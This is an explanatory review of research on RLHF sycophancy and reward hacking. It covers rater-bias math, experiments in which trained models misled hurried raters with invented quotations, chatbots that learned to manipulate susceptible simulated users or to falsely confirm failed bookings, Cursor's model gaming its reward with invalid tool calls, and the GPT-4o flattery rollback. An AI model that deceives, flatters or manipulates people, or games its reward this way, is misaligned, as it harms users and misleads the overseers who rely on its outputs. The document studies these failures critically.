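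The raters' bias enters through the reward. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' rewards determines how often raters prefer one to the other. If they prefer the first with probability *p*, the gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The gap is zero if raters choose each answer half the time. If they prefer agreeing answers to corrections 62% of the time, the gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove that when raters' preferences fit this model and there is enough data, the average reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction.

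For example, suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and each agreeing answer scores 0.5 while each correction scores 0. At strength 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e^0.5, or about 1.65, and a correction has a weight of 1. *Z* is then 0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.19. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is the product of the two shares and the difference in weights, which here is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.136. Dividing by *Z* gives an increase of about 11 percentage points, which brings the rate of agreement to 41%. At strength 4, an agreeing answer has a weight of about 7.4 and the rate reaches 76%.

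| Raters' preference | Starting rate of agreement | At strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 62% of the time | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| Agreement, 62% of the time | 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Correction, 62% of the time | 30% | 21% | 14% | 5% |

In the first row, a mild preference for agreement turns a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees, even though nobody has judged any more answers. The model in the second row almost always corrects the false belief to begin with, and it changes much less because training has few agreeing answers to amplify. If raters lean towards corrections instead, the same process makes the model more accurate.

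More episodes should bring a model closer to the ideal result for a given optimisation strength, but in this analysis they don't take it any further. The example also assumes that all answers of one kind earn the same reward. Without this assumption, whether agreement rises or falls can depend on β. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 5% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0, so that corrections average 0.25. At strength 0.25, agreement rises from 30% to 33%, but at strength 1 it falls to about 12%, because stronger optimisation concentrates on the few corrections that score 5.

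### How well the theory holds up

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement in this way. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three openly available reward models then scored the responses. The accurate responses scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher for roughly 30–40% of them.

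Next, they had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which optimises for the reward without further training. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. They also found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than before it, although this single comparison can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

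These experiments support the predicted direction of the change but don't measure its size in commercial systems. The reward models were small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies may use larger ones with better data. The instructions may also have affected the style of the responses, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to a warm, assured tone could favor agreeing responses even if it doesn't reward agreement itself. The formula also assumes ideal training, which real training only approximates.

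The researchers also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer. A user with a false belief may mistake a correction for an error, while an independent rater may know the correction is right. They did not test this, but if they are right, training on users' reactions would produce more sycophancy than training on independent raters' verdicts.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the reward gap and keep the agreement rate at its initial 30%, but would not lower it. They did not test this exact correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy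 when the system picked the best of several answers. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

### Practising on stored judgments

Much of the speed of RLHF comes from optimising repeatedly against stored human judgments, without waiting for a person to make new ones. This differs from repeated lobbying because an official who hears the same argument ten times can tire of it, consult a rival firm or discover that an earlier promise was false, whereas a fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training. The model being trained is more like a lobbyist who rehearses against a record of an official's past decisions and meets the official only once the pitch is ready.

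If developers warn or replace their raters in the middle of a training run, a fixed reward model will still score outputs based on the earlier judgments. To correct this, developers have to change the reward or train a new reward model on better labels. But they can check the reward model for bias before training starts, as Shapira and colleagues did, whereas nobody can test a regulator's future decisions before lobbying begins.

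## Does training on human feedback teach models to mislead hurried raters?

If a model's answers score well with a reward model but read badly, a developer who looks at a few of them will notice. The problem is more serious if the answers also fool people. The best-known test of whether this happens is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, which appeared online in 2024 and at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

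The models trained in the experiment did mislead people. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, because a later re-examination found that the training had left out most of the text the model needed. The experiment also can't show that the model influenced any rater during training, since people judged its outputs only after training ended.

### How the experiment worked

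The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task used problems from a collection called APPS, and the model had to write a Python program to solve each one.

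The researchers started with two openly available models of about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming. They first trained each model to imitate example answers, and then used RLHF with one of three rewards:

- The task-specific reading reward came from a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. Those people had no time limit.
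- The general reading reward came from a reward model that had learned from about 39,000 comparisons by ChatbotArena users.
- The programming reward was the rule that a program had to pass the two simplest tests. Its verdicts matched the raters' almost as closely as the raters' verdicts matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63.

The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They had hired 45 and 20 people, respectively, but dropped those who cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model. The remaining raters should have been harder to fool than the original group.

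The raters judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage provided, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. No rater saw the same question twice. Each rater gave their confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

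The raters had a financial reason to be accurate. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. In the programming task, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

### What happened to the raters' verdicts

Approval rose with all three rewards, while correctness barely improved.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
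|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The increase in false positive rates means that the trained model presented its wrong answers more convincingly. The increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions, because the rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

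With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than a coin toss. They also seem to have rejected more correct answers. Wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0, and the two would have risen by about the same amount if raters had only accepted more wrong answers. Some of these rejections may have been doubt, because unsure raters were counted as rejecting the answer.

The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. The raters didn't try less hard, either. On reading questions they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540. The programming result is statistically the weakest, since it rests on ten people and is only just significant at the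 usual threshold (*p* = 0.049).

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly afterwards. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or barely relevant to the answer, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments defended one answer throughout, and their logical errors were harder to spot. For a question about open access journals, which are free to read, the trained model supported its wrong answer with what looked like quotations about the billions that free access would add to the British and American economies. A rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

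Some of the quotations were real but selective. A rater who checked one against the passage would have found it there and might have trusted the answer more.

The trained model's incorrect programs were hard to read because they had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Raters relied on running tests instead, and these programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

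Wen and colleagues attribute these habits to flaws in the rewards. To test this, they trained the same models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. With this reward, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. The result supports their explanation, but it doesn't show whether the flaws in the other three rewards are typical of RLHF.

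### The missing stories

The main challenge comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model supplied with the original code chose B for 88.5% of questions.

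Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the stories. During RLHF, the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer correctly. A model that got all the answerable questions right and guessed the rest would score only about 56%.

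The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story, so the language model had a good chance of raising its reward by being persuasive and little chance of raising it by being right.

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what was missing.

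Chandna and colleagues then fixed the training. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2, which can handle at most 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered, instead of choosing first and justifying its choice later. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the exploitation disappeared.

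To see how much the stories mattered, they ran a partial ablation in which they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts.

| Model and prompts | Shortened stories, hidden from the reward model | Full stories for both |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
| New | Accuracy stayed near chance, without exploitation | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, without exploitation |

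The bottom row shows that access to the story greatly affected how much the model could learn. But the exploitation had already disappeared while the stories were still missing, so the results don't show that the missing stories caused it. Something about the new model or the new prompts must have removed it, and Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. In their summary, they attribute the exploitation entirely to the missing information, which their ablation does not establish. Their more cautious conclusion, that the original result is fragile, is well supported.

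The two teams also measured different things. Chandna and colleagues defined exploitation as rising reward with falling accuracy, whereas the most troubling result in the original study was that people accepted more of the wrong answers. A model could become more accurate and still argue more persuasively for its remaining errors. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model did this.

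Even if it did, raters might accept fewer wrong answers in total. Suppose they accepted 65.1% of the repaired model's wrong answers, as they did after RLHF with the task-specific reward. If the repaired model were 72% accurate, they would accept about 18 wrong answers per 100 questions. With a starting model that had 49% accuracy and a false positive rate of 41.0%, they would accept about 21. The repaired model would be safer overall, although raters would be less likely to catch each of its wrong answers.

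The re-examination also left two of the three rewards untested, because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors and the researchers had a small academic budget. They expect the task-specific reading reward to have the same problem, since that reward model was never given the stories either.

For programming, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But in the first version of their critique (2025), they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result. The critique therefore weakens the programming evidence least, though that evidence comes from only ten raters.

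### Whether the missing information was realistic

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They wanted to imitate supervision by people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article, and the judges in the earlier study that supplied their training data hadn't seen the full story either. They added that training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have to accept this. They had not told the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

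Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier study had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were real. Without the story or the tool, a reward model can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

The reply is reasonable about raters, who often know less than they need to. But Wen and colleagues gave their raters the whole passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for. The reply is weaker on the shortened stories, which limited what the model could learn and were unrelated to the quality of supervision. A developer who wanted correct answers would have an obvious reason to fix the problem.

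In the original study, the language model learned to persuade a judge that couldn't see the passage, and its arguments then also worked on people who could, which is more striking in light of the critique.

### Evidence from other experiments

If missing information is the main cause, it matters how often real evaluators lack it. In the shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), customers lacked it by design. A chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. During training, another language model played the customer and rated the chatbot at the end of each conversation. As training went on, the simulated customers grew more satisfied while their purchases served them worse. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, but neither did.

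Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. They compared the RLHF chatbot with one trained by an alternative method, in which the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation. Participants rated a chatbot out of 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements and could return it, and participants rated the chatbot again afterward.

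| Training method | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Share of purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings given after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at these would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The human study had no chatbot without either kind of training, so it can't show how much RLHF changed people's experience. The training also used no human feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth too, but it bases this on Liang and colleagues' RLHF models, so it is not independent confirmation.

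A model can also exploit a judge that has all the information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker Google model as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and solution. The trained model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. A model trained on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the exploitation began sooner.

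They then added a second player, a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer than it had without the critic. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote at length and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution.

These results make it unlikely that the exploitation Wen and colleagues saw was only an accident of their code. It appeared in other tasks and with a more capable model, and Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy also supports this conclusion. But both of the newer experiments used an AI system as the judge during training. A hurried person may resemble a weak AI judge in some ways, but nobody has shown that the same training would mislead both. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products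 that learned from users. They question how much it happens in ordinary training on paid raters' verdicts, and these experiments don't settle that.

### What the time limits did

The raters on the reading task had three minutes, far too little time to read the passages. A typical passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Many must have relied on the model's argument to decide which parts to look at. The programmers also used most of their ten minutes.

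The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, so for that reward, time pressure was present only in the test. Giving raters more time to label training data may therefore not be enough to prevent the problem if they still lack the information to judge well.

Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and never varied it, so their results can't show how many false positives came from haste. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, which suggests that careful readers can usually find them. But those people read the passage without also seeing a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

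More time would probably help against some kinds of misleading output more than others. A rater with a minute to search the passage can easily expose an invented quotation, but a misleading program may go undetected much longer. In one case, a program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. It would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing four official tests chosen at random. The rater's tests must have been much easier, so another hour spent writing similar ones might have revealed nothing. A shopper who can't see a product's features could also question Liang and colleagues' chatbot at length without learning the truth.

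A direct test would randomly assign raters, say, three, ten or thirty minutes to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. If the difference in false positive rates shrank as raters got more time, haste would explain much of the effect. If both rates fell but the difference stayed the same, RLHF would still be making wrong outputs harder to catch, even for careful raters.

A three-minute limit is plausible. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that raters of Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. More recently, a rater of Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her limit had dropped from 30 minutes per task to 15, according to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses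 of about 500 words. These accounts come from a few workers at one company's contractors, so they show that such limits exist but not how common they are.

### Whether the model influenced raters during training

Wen and colleagues trained their models against fixed rewards, so no raters judged the models' outputs during training. In the later evaluation, each rater judged outputs from before and after RLHF and made more mistakes on those from after. The extra mistakes are therefore due to the outputs and are not evidence of rater drift.

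A model could affect its own training without changing anyone's standards. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model may influence the preference data used in RLHF, causing training to amplify its biases. When raters compare the model's own outputs, the better-written answers may also tend to contain a certain bias. If raters choose those answers for the writing, the reward model will learn to favour the bias too.

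Researchers would have to follow raters as they judge successive versions of a model to find out whether the raters themselves change. At regular intervals, they could mix in outputs from a fixed set with trusted labels. If the raters' false positive rate on comparable outputs from this set rose over time, and rose less among similar raters who had not worked with the model, that would be evidence that working with the model had changed how raters judge.

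## When users are the raters, how fast does influence arise and get corrected?

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up has usually asked the question and may act on the answer. Training on users' reactions is the form of RLHF that comes closest to having the AI influence its raters in every interaction.

In one experiment, training on feedback from simulated users produced harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The best-documented real case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished withdrawing about five days after the release began. A milder form of the same problem lasted for months.

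### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of training on user reactions, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a version of Llama 3, an openly available model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both groups and started the next round with the updated version. Most runs used 160 conversations per environment in each round, so each group contained about ten conversations per environment.

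| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Replies that did not mention an error | To claim success when the booking tool had failed, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
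| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction asked for permission to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and told her she was only borrowing.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

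How long a few rounds would take depends on how often a company updates its model. Cursor can update Composer every five hours, so three updates would take 15 hours. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year, and at that pace three would take about seven months. The comparison is rough because a major update involves far more training than one round of the experiment.

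Williams and colleagues say their model gamed users' feedback. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in what users value. The simulated users judged by the same standards throughout, so the experiment demonstrates misjudgment but can't test whether raters' standards drift.

### Targeting a small minority

In the first therapy experiment, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is hard to believe of people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a mixture of users, in which as few as 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and appropriate advice to the others.

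The model could tell susceptible users from the rest because it was given a short profile of each user, and the profiles of susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up in which half the users were susceptible, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model still learned to target those who liked red. When the two groups' profiles and opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

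Training on paid raters' ratings offers less opportunity for this. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It has much more information about a user, from their questions and any stored memory of earlier conversations.

### What the safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through published tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. This makes sense if harmful behaviour depends on clues about the user that the test questions don't contain.

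Mixing standard safety examples into the training reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75% of the data. The test scores still improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

Filtering the conversations worked better. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to flag conversations with harmful replies, and removed them before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all. This is harder for users to detect than a false confirmation, which they would discover at the airport, because no booking has failed.

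The researchers also let the therapy model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. This reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate the user, though it almost always described the model's actions as being for the user's own good.

### Evidence from real users

Simulated users can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues also made harmful behaviour more likely to be rewarded, since the booking tool always failed and users who took a risk had a good experience. They wanted to show that manipulation could emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is, and they considered a similar experiment on real people too costly and possibly unethical. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, whereas a real customer could return to complain about a missing ticket or warn other people, which might speed up correction.

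In later work at Meta, which also produced the farewells described earlier, Han and colleagues ran a live A/B test that gave different groups of users different versions of a model. Users gave about one heart per 1,000 messages. The version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained without them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, according to a separate reward model trained on paid raters' judgments. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. If Meta had counted only hearts, this version would have looked like the best of the three it tested.

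Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average scores from the reward model for hearts closely tracked the rate at which real users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta team's work on AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On messages from real users, a reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Yet in a seven-day A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimisation. The problem lasted at least until the next version, and Meta deployed eight versions in about nine months, so correction probably took weeks.

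Nie and colleagues decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up. Users often gave no thumbs-up to useful clarifying questions, but gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team now uses these predictions only to help choose among replies for the training data. Their final test is still how much people use the product, which flattery may also increase.

Cursor's experience is more encouraging. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Through monitoring, the company noticed that the rate of edits had fallen sharply, and it changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make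 such exploits harder to get away with, so each one acts as a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where bad code tends to break, but a person whose poor business idea wins praise may not learn the truth for years, if ever.

### The GPT-4o update

An update OpenAI released in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI published most of the timeline on 2 May. The internal history comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

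| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier GPT-4o update |
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout of the new update begins |
| Friday 25 April | Rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback to the March version begins and takes about 24 hours |
| August | GPT-5 becomes the default model |

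The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* says the update lasted three days, which is the time from the end of the rollout to the start of the rollback. Some users had the model for longer because OpenAI had tried it on a small group before the release.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. All three accounts point to user approval, but none includes a test of the thumbs signal on its own, so it's unclear how much of the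 sycophancy it caused.

### Why approval gave no warning

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, also looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

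If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on all of these measures. The training had targeted users' approval, and the A/B tests then checked the result against much the same approval. More testers would only have made the estimate of approval more precise.

The warning before release came from experienced testers at OpenAI, some of whom felt that the new version was slightly off. These testers try models themselves and compare their behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version anyway because users in the A/B tests had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

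The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. OpenAI has a reason to describe the warning as vague, while employees who disliked the update may remember it as clearer than it was. We also can't judge the testers' reliability from one correct warning without knowing how often they had objected to updates that turned out to be harmless.

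After the release, users noticed the sycophancy. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The flattery was easy to see because the user already knew the idea was bad. Someone with a sincere plan would have had more reason to give the same reply a thumbs-up. Users could recognise sycophancy, but their ratings of individual answers did not show it.

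### How much the rollback fixed

The March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because the March update had improved the model at maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them.

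Altman and other leaders had already received strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person had. OpenAI was monitoring conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress. The default model did not become less validating until GPT-5 in August. The most obvious flattery therefore lasted about five days, while the milder kind lasted more than four months.

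Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises were or which version of the model contributed to them. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but it does show that a tiny percentage of users can include many vulnerable people. An average rating across all users would barely reflect them, much as Williams and colleagues' tests missed the targeting of 2% of users.

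The April case shows that a company can reverse a bad update within days, whereas bank supervisors can leave a problem they have already identified unresolved for years. But it helped that the flattery was blatant enough for users to mock, that the previous version was ready to use, and that OpenAI controlled which model everyone received. If people had been running their own copies, OpenAI could not have withdrawn them all.

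The case is also well known because people noticed the problem. A subtler bias that users kept rewarding might never lead to a rollback, so five days is a poor estimate of how long correction usually takes. Restoring an old model also doesn't reverse what users have already done on the withdrawn model's advice, such as starting quarrels or stopping their medicines.

### What developers have changed

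After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models. It also said that behaviour and personality problems could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good, that it would give hands-on testing more weight, and that volunteers might try some models early. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

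OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that pleases people at first but disappoints them later, though how much it helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Users were more likely to return daily to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that using return visits to measure satisfaction may reward some of the same behaviour as using hearts.

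GPT-5 reduced sycophancy, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists among the model's main advances. According to results quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

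OpenAI updated the model again in October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this work reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%, and it introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Language models grade the answers, which makes it practical to repeat the tests for every update. However, Williams and colleagues found that AI judges recognised open encouragement of harm much better than subtle steering.

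*GPT-5s Are Alive* describes the move away from obvious flattery as a large short-term improvement, but warns that training against one visible fault may teach models to flatter people without their noticing. The booking experiment is a small example, since filtering out lies left a model that nudged users instead. It is not known whether the same has happened in commercial chatbots, and a test for obvious flattery could not settle the question.

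Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate some sycophancy. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

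The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In March 2026, Science published a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues of 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that when people described something they had done and asked for advice, the models approved of it 49 percentage points more often on average than human respondents, who approved 39% of the time. The study also tested the models on about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum. Most commenters had judged the writer of each story to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. This is a weaker standard than a trusted label on a factual question, because a forum's majority can be mistaken about a quarrel. The study also doesn't cover models released since.

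The same study included an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again, so a developer who judged it by trust or repeat use would have counted the flattery as a success.

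## Does influence on a rater last beyond one interaction?

RLHF can exploit a rater's misjudgments without changing the rater, whereas regulatory capture changes the regulator. If contact with a model causes rater drift, a gradual change in how a rater scores answers, even tiny effects could add up over thousands of answers.

### How small shifts add up

If a shift has a half-life of *h* and contacts are *t* apart, the share that survives until the next contact is *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*). If each contact adds a shift of *d*, the total right after the *n*th contact is *d*(1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*).

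Suppose a rater judges an answer every ten minutes for eight hours a day, and each answer makes the rater 0.01 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers. The table counts only working time.

| Half-life of a shift | Share surviving until the next answer | Total after a day (48 answers) | After three weeks (720) | After a year (12,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 89% | 0.09 points | 0.09 points | 0.09 points |
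| Three weeks | 99.9% | 0.47 points | 5.2 points | 10.4 points |

If the shifts in a rater's judgment fade within hours, the total shift stops growing on the first day. If they last for weeks, shifts too small to notice in any single answer add up to make the rater about ten percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers.

The level at which the total settles depends on the number of contacts per half-life. The rater in the first row has six. An official who meets a lobbyist once a quarter, and whose shifts take two years to halve, has eight. If each contact had the same effect on both, the official would end up somewhat more changed than the rater, despite having four contacts a year instead of 12,000.

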